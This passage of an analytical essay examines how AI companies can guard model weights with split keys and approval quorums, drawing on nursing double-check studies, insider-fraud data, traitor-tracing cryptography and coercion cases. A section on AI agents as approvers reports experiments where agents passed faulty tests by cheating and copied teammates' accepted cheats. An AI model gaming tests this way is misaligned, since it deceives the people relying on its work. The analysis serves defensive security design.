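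If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their lapses were unrelated, together they would catch about 89%. The double check caught far fewer. Two likely reasons are loafing and errors that are hard for anyone to spot. Either would also reduce the benefit of requiring a second safety approval for access to model weights.

Independent checks are also rare in practice. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an earlier study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of these checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went. The researchers found no association between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors. That comparison is not very precise, because nurses skipped or cut short only about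 6% of the required checks. When a second check was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors than the rest.

Checkers can also miss an error in a step they are discussing. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that could still have been corrected when nurses double-checked. All 29 reached the simulated patient, although the nurses had discussed the incorrect step in 14 cases.

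Evidence from a different task is more encouraging. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. Each of two experiments compared about 20 people working alone with 40 working in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. There was no sign of loafing when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, but second inspectors spent less time searching when the marks were visible. Teams still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

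A systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies of hospital practice, and their quality was mixed. Double checks may work better for some errors than for others. In a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, double checks clearly helped nurses notice a wrong vial, but the gain for doses based on a patient's weight was not statistically significant (NursingCenter, 2019). Comparing two labels is easier than redoing a calculation, just as a share holder can compare two cluster names more easily than judge whether an experiment is safe.

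Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, and cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them. Errors did not increase in a study of 4,417 children over 40 months. An AI company should still require a second approver for access to model weights, because these studies mostly concern honest mistakes, and a second approver also prevents one dishonest employee from acting alone. But the company should not assume that the second approver will spot a well-disguised request.

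### Approving what a senior person wants

Share holders may also approve a request even though they suspect something is wrong. In medicine, junior staff often find it hard to challenge senior ones.

*Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of cancer-care staff, found that between 45% and 96% said they would speak up about a colleague's error or broken rule, depending on the situation. Lower-ranking staff found the decision harder and more uncomfortable. Discomfort predicted silence almost as strongly as potential harm to the patient predicted speaking up.

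*Conflict in intensive care units*, a review, cites research in which 71% of trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% would raise that doctor's unprofessional behaviour. When an executive gives a vague reason for wanting a copy of the weights, the share holder's situation is probably closer to the second case, because they have to question the executive's conduct. The review also found that senior doctors' behaviour on ward rounds strongly affects whether others feel safe to speak, so executives could make refusals easier by welcoming them.

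People also feel less responsible when they can attribute an action to someone in authority. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as one of the most consistent causes of obedience in earlier research. A quorum may weaken holders' sense of responsibility in this way, since each can assume that the others have checked the request or that the most senior holder will take the blame.

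### How large software companies handle approvals

Google's *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes in unusual detail what the company calls multi-party authorisation. An employee who wants to do something sensitive sends a request, and software checks it against a policy. The policy can require a colleague's approval and a reason tied to a record such as a support ticket. The software can then check that the ticket exists and concerns the right customer, which would be hard to do with a free-text reason. The access can also expire automatically.

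Google applies similar limits to the programs it runs. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes controls meant to stop any employee acting alone from accessing user data without authorisation and a justification, even indirectly by deploying new code. These controls are approval software, but a company with a split key would face the same human problems.

Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over the engineer's desk. They consider such a system of little value unless the technology and the social dynamics "allow someone to say no", and advise companies to make sure of this before building one.

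They also recommend approving narrow actions where possible. Someone who approves one specific command knows much better what it will do than someone who approves general access to a group of machines. But narrow approvals mean more requests. A share holder who receives 20 a day will see about 5,000 in a working year. Reviewing each one properly, at 15 minutes per request, would take five hours a day, so the holder will almost certainly start to skim.

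Nearly all of those requests will be harmless, which makes the problem worse. Cymek describes a "low-prevalence effect" in tasks such as baggage screening, where people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Familiarity has a similar effect on nurses. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, quotes a nurse who saw no need to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

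A company should therefore save its quorum for decisions that deserve attention. Approving a program once, instead of approving every server restart, removes many requests. Software can also reject obviously improper requests, such as those naming an unregistered cluster, before they reach a person. Rivas and colleagues suggested that an automatic check against set policies might have prevented the Bybit theft.

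### Signing a statement that people can read

Holders of key shares could sign a short statement of what they are approving, such as "Load version 3 of this model onto cluster 7, to answer customers' requests, until noon on 4 June." The statement would also include fingerprints of the encrypted file and of the program that will receive the key.

Ana's device would display the statement and, if she agreed, sign it. It would then encrypt her share so that only the named program on the named cluster could read it. That program would rebuild the key only if it received enough shares with matching statements before the deadline. If her device and the program worked as intended, an attacker could no longer use Ana's approval for a different destination. Software can check the version, the destination and the expiry time, but people still have to judge whether the stated purpose is true.

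An experiment with cryptocurrency users suggests that readable statements help people judge requests. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) gave one group an ordinary wallet screen and another a version with a plain-language summary and a coloured risk warning. The share of people who wrongly approved unlimited access to their funds fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and the share who approved a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. People with the summaries were also more likely to approve harmless requests, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

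The paper reports 128 participants, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people. With groups that small, the improvement on the phishing request could be due to chance, though the other improvement is too large to dismiss easily. Participants also risked none of their own money, and each made only six decisions, too few to show whether the benefit would last through months of routine requests.

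Someone has to write and maintain the software that produces the summaries, and a mistake in it could mislead every share holder at once. At Bybit, a clear summary on the same web page would not have helped, because the attackers could have changed the summary too.

### Separate screens and separate evidence

Each share holder therefore needs a display that the requester's computer can't alter. Google requires employees to confirm very risky requests on a locked-down phone, so an attacker who controls their workstation can't act unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues found that giving people a second, more secure workstation was expensive and hard to sustain, so they prefer phones. Share holders could read and sign their statements on such phones, ideally with software from more than one team, so that a single compromised developer couldn't deceive them all.

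A separate screen doesn't help a safety reviewer whose only information comes from the person making the request. The Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to understand the task, and a safety reviewer similarly needs to know enough to disagree. The company could have the staff who tested the model send the results directly to the reviewer, and let the reviewer question the people who will use the weights. It could also hide the other approvals until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

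Independent checking takes time. In the trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, it added about five minutes to each set of medicines. Investigating a request for weights could take hours. Independent checkers may also refuse more requests by mistake. In Cymek's experiments, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors did. The extra work is hardly worthwhile for a routine restart, but it is worthwhile for a request to send a copy of the weights outside the company.

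### Making it easier to refuse

A junior share holder who has to justify a refusal to an executive may find it easier to approve. The company could let holders refuse without giving reasons, and have the system report only that the request lacks enough approvals. In a small compartment the executive might still guess who refused. As another safeguard, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting people refer an approval to a security or investigations team afterwards. That may be too late for weights, since the requester could already have copied them.

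When share holders refuse without explanation, the company can't easily tell a serious concern from a misunderstanding or a grudge. It could ask for reasons later, in confidence, through someone who does not manage the share holder. It should also prevent requesters from choosing their own approvers, because requesters will learn to avoid the ones who refuse.

### Testing the approvers

Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, partly because screeners find real threats more reliably when they see threats more often. A company could test the people who hold its key shares by sending them improper requests, such as ones with the wrong model version or a destination that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Their responses would give the company some evidence of whether they read what they approve.

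A few tests won't prove much. If a share holder refuses all 20 improper test requests in a year, their true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Combining results across holders would give a better estimate of the group's performance, but might hide one person who approves everything. The tests also need to resemble the requests an attacker would make, because holders who learn to spot crude fakes may still miss a subtle one.

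An insider caught making an improper request could claim that it was a test, so the company should record each test in advance with someone outside the quorum. It should also use a dummy file with its own key for the tests, so that a mistaken approval can't release the real weights.

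## How well do quorums withstand insider collusion?

Test requests that share holders should refuse can catch one who approves everything without reading it, but they won't catch one who is helping a colleague steal the weights, because that person can refuse every test and approve only the request the two of them planned.

Secret sharing guarantees that colluding insiders who don't meet the quorum learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. Under the base rule, which needs one of three security officers and two of five executives, all five executives could pool their shares and still learn nothing. Coming close to the quorum doesn't help either, so an officer who has recruited one executive knows nothing about the key until a second joins.

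Once the second executive joins, the guarantee no longer applies. An authorised group can rebuild the key for any purpose, including theft. If the three can copy their shares and get hold of the encrypted file, they can rebuild the key and decrypt it on a laptop at home, where the company keeps no logs. The company can make this harder by sealing the shares in tamper-resistant devices. It can also give only people who hold no shares access to the encrypted file, so the thieves need a fourth person.

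### How much depends on independence

Suppose each share holder has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to misuse a share, and that one person's corruption has no bearing on another's. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that the base rule fails is then:

- At least one of three officers is corrupt: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297
- At least two of five executives are corrupt: 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00098
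- Both are true: 0.0297 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.000029, or about one in 34,000

Some events could corrupt everybody at once. The staff might all come to believe that the weights should be public, or the company might collapse and leave them with worthless stock and access to valuable weights. If the chance of such an event is one in a thousand, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.000029 to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000029, or about 0.00103. That is about 35 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

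| Rule | No common cause | A common cause affects everyone | A common cause affects only executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the eight officers and executives | 0.000054 | 0.00105 | 0.00105 |
| Base rule | 0.000029 | 0.00103 | 0.000059 |
| Safety-team rule | 0.0000011 | 0.00100 | 0.0000023 |

Requiring one of the four safety staff as well makes a corrupt quorum about 25 times less likely when people act independently, but reduces the risk by only 3% when a common cause affects everyone. Compartments are more useful when the common cause affects only one of them. If it affects only the executives, the risk doubles under the base rule but rises almost twentyfold under the plain threshold. A company therefore gains more from giving shares to people with different managers, friends and financial interests than from adding another person much like the rest.

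Adding holders can increase the risk of collusion, just as it increases the risk of a mistaken approval. With ten security officers instead of three, the base rule's risk without a common cause more than triples, to about 0.000094.

Giving one person the whole key would carry a risk of about 0.011. The base rule is about ten times safer, even with the common cause that affects everyone. Splitting the key is therefore still worthwhile, though the possibility of collusion is a reason to choose share holders carefully.

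### How often insiders work together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Almost half involved more than one person:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
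| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

In technology companies, 54% of fraud cases involved collusion. Nearly a third of these frauds involved at least three people, which is worrying because the base rule requires three.

ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the survey doesn't show that a third of all fraud involves three people. Large frauds may need more people, so this selection probably exaggerates how common collusion is. The survey also leaves out undiscovered conspiracies, because the investigation had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure who was responsible. Some accomplices were suppliers or customers, who wouldn't hold key shares. ACFE suggests that groups can get round controls more easily, but the larger losses don't prove that collusion causes greater harm.

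*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a collection of cases for managers of nuclear facilities, cites a database of crimes in which insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the total. This is much lower than ACFE's figure, but the database covers a different set of crimes. Even 10% is far more than we would expect if insiders were rarely corrupt and became so independently of each other.

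Bunn and Sagan's examples come from organisations that screened people carefully. In 1998, insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her. One was a long-standing favourite and the other had recently joined. Both were Sikhs, and a few months earlier the government had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, so a single event may have given both men their motive. Before the murder, officials had added security staff at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Bunn and Sagan also describe a bank robbery that needed the cooperation of two managers, but the criminals obtained it by threatening the managers' families.

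Nuclear security experts seem to underestimate the danger of insiders colluding. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most agreed that a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders. Bunn and Sagan recommend designing security to withstand a small group wherever possible, and having a red team look for ways such a group could succeed. An AI company could do the same by asking an officer and two executives to plan a theft on paper.

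### Are two people more honest than one?

Many organisations use a two-person rule, which Europeans often call the "four-eyes principle", to prevent corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with a standard corruption game and found that it increased corrupt behaviour. In their messages to each other, team members mostly argued about how to earn the most, which crowded out any concern for others.

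*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to decide together, to the side offering a bribe. Adding a second person made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on the situation.

One possible reason is that partners who share the proceeds encourage each other. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs of people in Germany play a dice game for 20 rounds. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then also rolled a die in private and reported the number. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

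Honest players would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds. People who played both roles alone also cheated, but less, reporting matches in 55% of rounds. Five first players claimed a six in every round, and all five of their partners claimed a match in every round. Among the other 15 pairs, only a third of the second players claimed a match every time.

Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player one euro per round regardless of the dice. Matches fell to about 42% of rounds, still well above the honest rate. Fixing the first player's pay instead had much the same effect, even though only the second player could make the numbers match. A British experiment also found a difference between shared and fixed pay.

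These players cheated an experimenter out of a few euros with no risk of getting caught, while an employee who steals a model's weights risks prison. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many share holders would collude. The finding about pay is more useful. If the security officer and the executives all earn a bonus when a model launches on time, they have the same reason to approve a doubtful request. The company could pay the people in at least one compartment a salary that doesn't depend on the launch.

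The experiments also made collusion easier than it would be in a company. Each player already had a partner, but an employee who wants to steal weights has to find accomplices, and anyone they ask might report them. If each employee held the whole key, a thief would not need accomplices.

### Tracing a share that someone sells

A company that can't prevent collusion might still deter it by identifying the culprits afterwards, but ordinary secret sharing doesn't help. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain that a full quorum in common threshold schemes can frame innocent colleagues by calculating and selling their shares. It can also sell the rebuilt key, which doesn't show who rebuilt it.

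Cryptographers have had more success with groups that are too small to rebuild the key but sell the shares they have. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a collector who advertises for shares and pays each holder who sends one. The collector also supplies a method of disguising the shares, so that sellers feel safe. In their scheme, each share has two parts:

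- The holder alone knows one part. A dishonest dealer therefore can't forge evidence against an honest holder, even with everyone else's help.
- The other part is a share of a secret that only the dealer knows, which the dealer can use to trace a seller.

The scheme has a good chance of identifying at least one seller, with evidence that a judge can check. To use it, the company must obtain the collector's program, the disguising method and the disguised shares. It could get these if the police seized them or if the collector was secretly working for the company. The basic scheme also requires a threshold of at least four, but the base rule needs only three people, one officer and two executives.

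*Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), a later paper, shows how to identify the seller with less evidence, by only running the buyer's program, without seeing inside it. The toy shares illustrate roughly how this can work. Suppose executive 1 sells the share 5, and the buyer puts it into a program that produces the executive number, 9, when given another executive's share. The company gets hold of the program and tries every share. Those of executives 2, 3, 4 and 5 all produce 9, but executive 1's doesn't, which identifies executive 1 as the seller. That share fails because the program already has that point, and one point can't determine a line.

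A real buyer would try to hide this pattern, and researchers are still working out which tricks they can defeat. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extended tracing from simple thresholds to general access structures, such as those in the two test cases. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found it easy to build programs that escaped all the earlier schemes, and presented stronger schemes that also work for general access structures. But Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, proved an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier inputs. Such a program might detect the testing and stop responding.

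All these schemes deal with groups smaller than a quorum. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) excludes groups that reach a quorum because they can rebuild and leak the secret by themselves, "without leaving a meaningful tracing target". Tracing could therefore discourage an executive from selling a single share to a stranger, but it wouldn't identify an officer and two executives who rebuilt the key together.

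Boneh and colleagues show how to identify at least one member of a colluding quorum if the quorum builds a program that decrypts messages and sells it. Their method applies to threshold decryption, in which the holders never rebuild the key. Each holder uses a share to do part of the decryption, and someone combines the results. Investigators can feed the program malformed messages and use its responses to identify a culprit. The colluders can avoid this by keeping the program and anonymously offering to decrypt messages.

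Colluding insiders can avoid being traced even more easily when the encrypted file contains model weights. They can decrypt it once and sell the weights, which contain no trace of anybody's share. A buyer would need the decryption program only to open files that the company hadn't created yet. This could matter if the company encrypted each new checkpoint with the same public key for years, because one corrupt quorum could then sell access to every later model.

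### How large a penalty would have to be

*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the penalty that would deter such a sale. In the paper's model, colluders care only about money, and a penalty deters them only if it at least equals the value of everything one leak unlocks.

Suppose a company makes 12 monthly checkpoints, each worth $10 million to a buyer. If one key opens them all, the penalty must be at least $120 million. If each checkpoint has a separate key and a leak of one reveals nothing about the others, a $10 million penalty is enough.

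Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If three colluders would lose a combined $30 million in fines, pay and stock, but the company has only a 10% chance of identifying them, the expected penalty is $3 million. That is too little to deter them with either separate keys or a single key. If better tracing raised the chance to 50%, the expected penalty would be $15 million, which is enough with separate keys but far too little with a single key.

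These sums are invented, but the weights of a leading model could easily be worth more than any penalty an employee can pay. Financial penalties also won't deter someone who leaks the weights out of conviction. Changing keys often is more promising because it makes each leak less valuable. Lin and colleagues warn that this doesn't work if the holders keep long-lived shares that can open later files. Locking those shares inside devices is not enough, because the holders could give the devices to the buyer.

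### Giving colluders a reason to confess

Another way to deter a full quorum from colluding is to make its members distrust one another. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme called secret sharing with snitching, in which any colluder can prove to an outside judge that the group rebuilt the secret illegally. Each member has to worry that another will confess first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The scheme assumes that the colluders don't fully trust one another, so it would be less useful against a group of close friends.

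*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) adds deposits, which the holders pay in advance. A colluder who exposes the others earns a reward, and the others lose their deposits. Such rewards could tempt people to make false accusations. Because a quorum can calculate an innocent holder's share, the design doesn't let anyone use a holder's private share as evidence against that holder. *ETHTID* (2021), which describes a system for releasing secrets on Ethereum at an agreed time, includes no such reward and raises the concern that one might encourage members to collude just to frame a colleague.

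A company could get part of the benefit without any new cryptography by promising a reward and lenient treatment to the first share holder who reports a plot. Suppose each person a thief approaches has a 30% chance of reporting it. An officer who needs two executives would then have a 49% chance of recruiting both without a report. If the officer also needed someone from the safety team, the chance would fall to 34%. A careful thief would improve these odds by approaching the people least likely to report the plot.

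In practice, colleagues often don't report suspicious behaviour. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Mobley had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told some of them about a coming holy war. The rules required workers to report such behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insider IT sabotage, in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or co-worker. A rule that depends on share holders reporting one another needs a channel they trust and managers who act on reports.

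### AI agents as approvers

An AI company may want AI agents to approve access requests, since they can read thousands without fatigue or fear of an executive. But several copies of one model are not independent share holders. Suppose a disguised request has a 5% chance of fooling the model. Three independent reviewers with that error rate would all approve it only about once in 8,000 attempts. Three copies with the same instructions would probably make the same mistake, so the chance that all three approve it would stay close to 5%.

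Using different models in a quorum helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so a company that chooses the best models may be more likely to get shared mistakes.

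*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Legal questions differ from access requests, but these results suggest that 15 votes may not amount to 15 separate checks.

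Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that used six leading models. In most of the experiments, agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents cheated 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when they could see only honest work.

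Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents cut the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid studied only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it isn't clear that agents would approve improper requests for weights in the same way. The agents were also imitating rather than conspiring, but a quorum still fails if several approvers copy one bad decision.

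A company that uses AI approvers should therefore keep them from seeing one another's decisions and start a fresh agent for each request. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that started with an empty record.

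Whoever administers a machine that holds a share can supply its approval. If the machine is an agent, the administrator only has to change its instructions or replace the model. The company should therefore count that person as a share holder too, and give each agent a different administrator.

The AI reviewer's success in spotting cheats suggests that agents could still be useful as an additional check. The safest way to add them is as a separate compartment that the rule requires on top of the human ones. If the company instead counted an agent as a fourth security officer, a thief could fool the agent and avoid the three human officers. With a separate compartment, a thief who fools the agent still needs a human officer and two executives.

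## What if a whole department, or the whole company, is coerced?

Coercion, which means forcing share holders to take part or to refuse, can work on many people at once. A manager can threaten to dismiss a whole team, and a government can give an order to a whole company. A thief who needs willing accomplices, by contrast, has to recruit them one at a time, and any of them might report the plot.

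The number of approvals a rule requires is a poor guide to how well it resists coercion of a whole department or company. In *SoK*, Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026) surveyed 77 papers on recovering cryptographic keys, mostly for cryptocurrency. They point out that someone who coerces an institution's officers can satisfy a policy that requires two of them to approve. They also found that many designs cover lost keys in more detail than coercion.

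### Listing the people a coercer could capture together

A company can ask which sets of people someone could capture together, instead of how many people might be corrupt. *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 1997) introduced this idea for calculations made jointly by people who distrust one another. The list of these sets is called an adversary structure. Writing down the largest sets is enough, because anyone who can capture a set can also capture part of it.

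Take the company with three security officers, five executives and four safety staff, and suppose that a coercer could capture any one department but no more. A rule then has to pass two tests:

- **Secrecy:** no capturable set contains an authorised group, so the coercer can't rebuild the key.
- **Access:** if a whole capturable set refuses, the people left over still contain an authorised group.

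*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) uses the same access test for computer networks. For every set of machines that might fail together, some quorum must include none of them.

| Rule | Can one captured department open the weights? | Can the others open them if it refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the eight officers and executives | Yes, the officers or the executives can | Yes |
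| Base rule | No | Not without the officers or the executives |
| Safety-team rule | No | No |
| Any two of the three departments | No | Yes |

The plain threshold fails the secrecy test because a coercer who captures all five executives has more than enough shares. The base rule has the opposite problem, because a coercer can lock the company out by capturing only the officers or only the executives.

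### Any two of three departments

The last rule in the table passes both tests, and the company can implement it with the line from the first secret-sharing example, 7 + 3x modulo 11. Each department gets one point on the line. Every security officer holds 10, and every member of the safety staff holds 5. The dealer splits the executives' number, 2, so that any two executives can rebuild it. One department alone learns nothing about the key, 7, but any two departments can recover it by combining their points.

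This version lets one officer and one member of the safety staff open the weights by themselves, which makes ordinary collusion easier. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt quorum is about 0.12%, roughly 42 times as high as under the base rule. Requiring two people from each of two departments reduces that chance to about one in a million. The rule still passes both tests, though each approval now requires four people.

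The more serious drawback is that officers and executives can now unlock the weights even if all four safety staff object. A short proof shows that no arrangement of shares can avoid this.

If a rule makes the safety team's approval mandatory, every authorised group includes someone from the team. A coercer who makes the whole team refuse then leaves no authorised group able to act, so the rule fails the access test. If the company can still open the weights when the whole team refuses, some authorised group must have no safety staff in it. That group can open the weights at any time, even when the team refuses because it thinks the request is dangerous, since the shares are the same whether or not the refusal is coerced.

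A company can't get around this by keeping a second copy of the weights under the any-two rule for emergencies, because officers and executives could use that copy whenever the safety team refused. It has to decide which failure would be worse. Being locked out is usually less harmful, because the company can often wait until the team is free again and may already have decrypted copies running. Requiring the safety team's approval seems better for most companies, if they can tolerate the risk of losing access for a long time.

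Three departments are also the fewest that can pass both tests if a coercer can capture any one of them. With only officers and executives, the officers would have to be able to open the weights even if the executives refused. A coercer who captured the officers could then steal the key.

The same argument applies whenever two capturable sets cover everyone. If no two do, the company can pass both tests by authorising every group that doesn't fit inside a single capturable set. The captured people then have no quorum. The remaining people do have one, because if they also fitted inside a capturable set, that set and the captured one would together cover everyone.

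Cachin and Tackmann need a stricter condition for their networks, that no three sets together cover everyone, because captured machines may send false messages. Captured share holders might also enter false shares, but the dealer can sign each share in advance so the others can recognise a fake.

A plain threshold can pass both tests if it is high enough. With 12 share holders and at most five in one department, a threshold of six or seven would work. But every approval would then need at least six people, and a coercer who controlled the executives would need only one more person to reach a threshold of six.

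Cryptobern's *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* describes a more elaborate rule for an organisation with 16 members and four areas. Each area has one senior member and four junior ones, some of whom serve two areas. An area approves if its senior member and two of its juniors agree, and the organisation acts if three areas approve. This rule has 792 minimal quorums but can be written in a few lines. A coercer who captured one whole area could not make the organisation act, or stop the other three areas from doing so.

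### Managers, employers and countries

These results assume that the sets of people who can be captured together are the departments, and often they aren't. Suppose the security officers and the safety staff report to the same manager, who can dismiss all seven. They then form one capturable set, and under the any-two rule they can open the weights without the executives. No rule can pass both tests in this case, because the seven staff and the five executives together cover all 12 share holders. The company would have to change who reports to whom.

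All 12 people also have the same employer. If someone can coerce the company, the capturable set includes everyone. It contains every authorised group and leaves nobody outside, so every internal rule fails both tests. A share holder can still refuse and accept dismissal or prosecution, whereas refusing would achieve nothing if the company held the whole key. But the rule then depends entirely on individual share holders having the courage to refuse. A chief executive who can lawfully replace them may not need to threaten anyone.

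Share holders in the same country are subject to the same courts and police. If all the share holders are in two countries, and either government could capture everyone on its territory, no rule can both prevent the captured share holders from acting alone and let the others act without them. With three countries, a rule that requires share holders from any two of them can do both.

The company can protect against the capture of a department or a country by writing the key as the sum of two numbers. Any two departments can rebuild the first number, and any two countries can rebuild the second. Each person holds a share of both. This works if the company spreads each department across the countries, since anyone who captured the London office would also capture a security team based entirely in London.

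These sets change when people travel. If all the share holders attend a company retreat in one country, its government could capture the whole quorum that week.

### One cloud account at Multichain

Multichain ran a "bridge" that let people move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. It used multi-party computation, in which several servers, called nodes, share control of the funds. According to the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), Fantom, a customer that later sued, contended that Multichain's user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

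On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The rest of the team then found that the node operators' access keys no longer worked. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quoted the team's explanation that all the node servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else could log on to. The police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases (lists of words that can restore a wallet).

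Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that Zhaojun's family later used information from a home computer to get into the cloud platform, and gave the engineers limited access to fix technical problems. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Zhaojun's sister found a login from an IP address in Kunming. She then moved the remaining assets elsewhere, the police detained her too, and Multichain shut down.

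It is unclear who made the first transfer. Blockworks attributed it to Zhaojun and the sister, but *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, reports that the company blamed an unknown party and described the sister's later transfer of about $107 million as an attempt to preserve the funds. The court decided the case without hearing from Multichain, so the court's account of the facts is mainly Fantom's. But the court noted Multichain's public admission that the chief executive had ultimate control, which agrees with what the team told the press.

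More nodes would not have helped, because one account controlled them all. The arrangement failed the access test in May, when the team couldn't log on, and the secrecy test in July, when somebody moved the money. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving 12 people separate shares and storing them all in one cloud account or password manager. An auditor should ask who can log on to each place that stores a share, who can reset that person's password, and who pays the bill.

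### When the government gives the order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was an export-control directive, which normally keeps sensitive technology from going abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

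CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. It publicly disagreed with the directive but did not resist it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

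The directive concerned who could use the models, not key shares, and there is no public sign that the government asked for the weights or the key. A key quorum would have made no difference, because the models were already running and Anthropic could switch them off without decrypting anything.

The directive is still useful for drawing capturable sets, because it singled people out by nationality, wherever they lived. A similar order might stop foreign employees from using their key shares, if the government counted that as access to the model. Suppose two of the three security officers and three of the five executives are foreign nationals. The remaining officer and two executives would be just enough to meet the base rule. If all three officers were foreign nationals, nobody could open the weights. A company that has spread its share holders across several countries might therefore lose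 many of them to one order from its home government.

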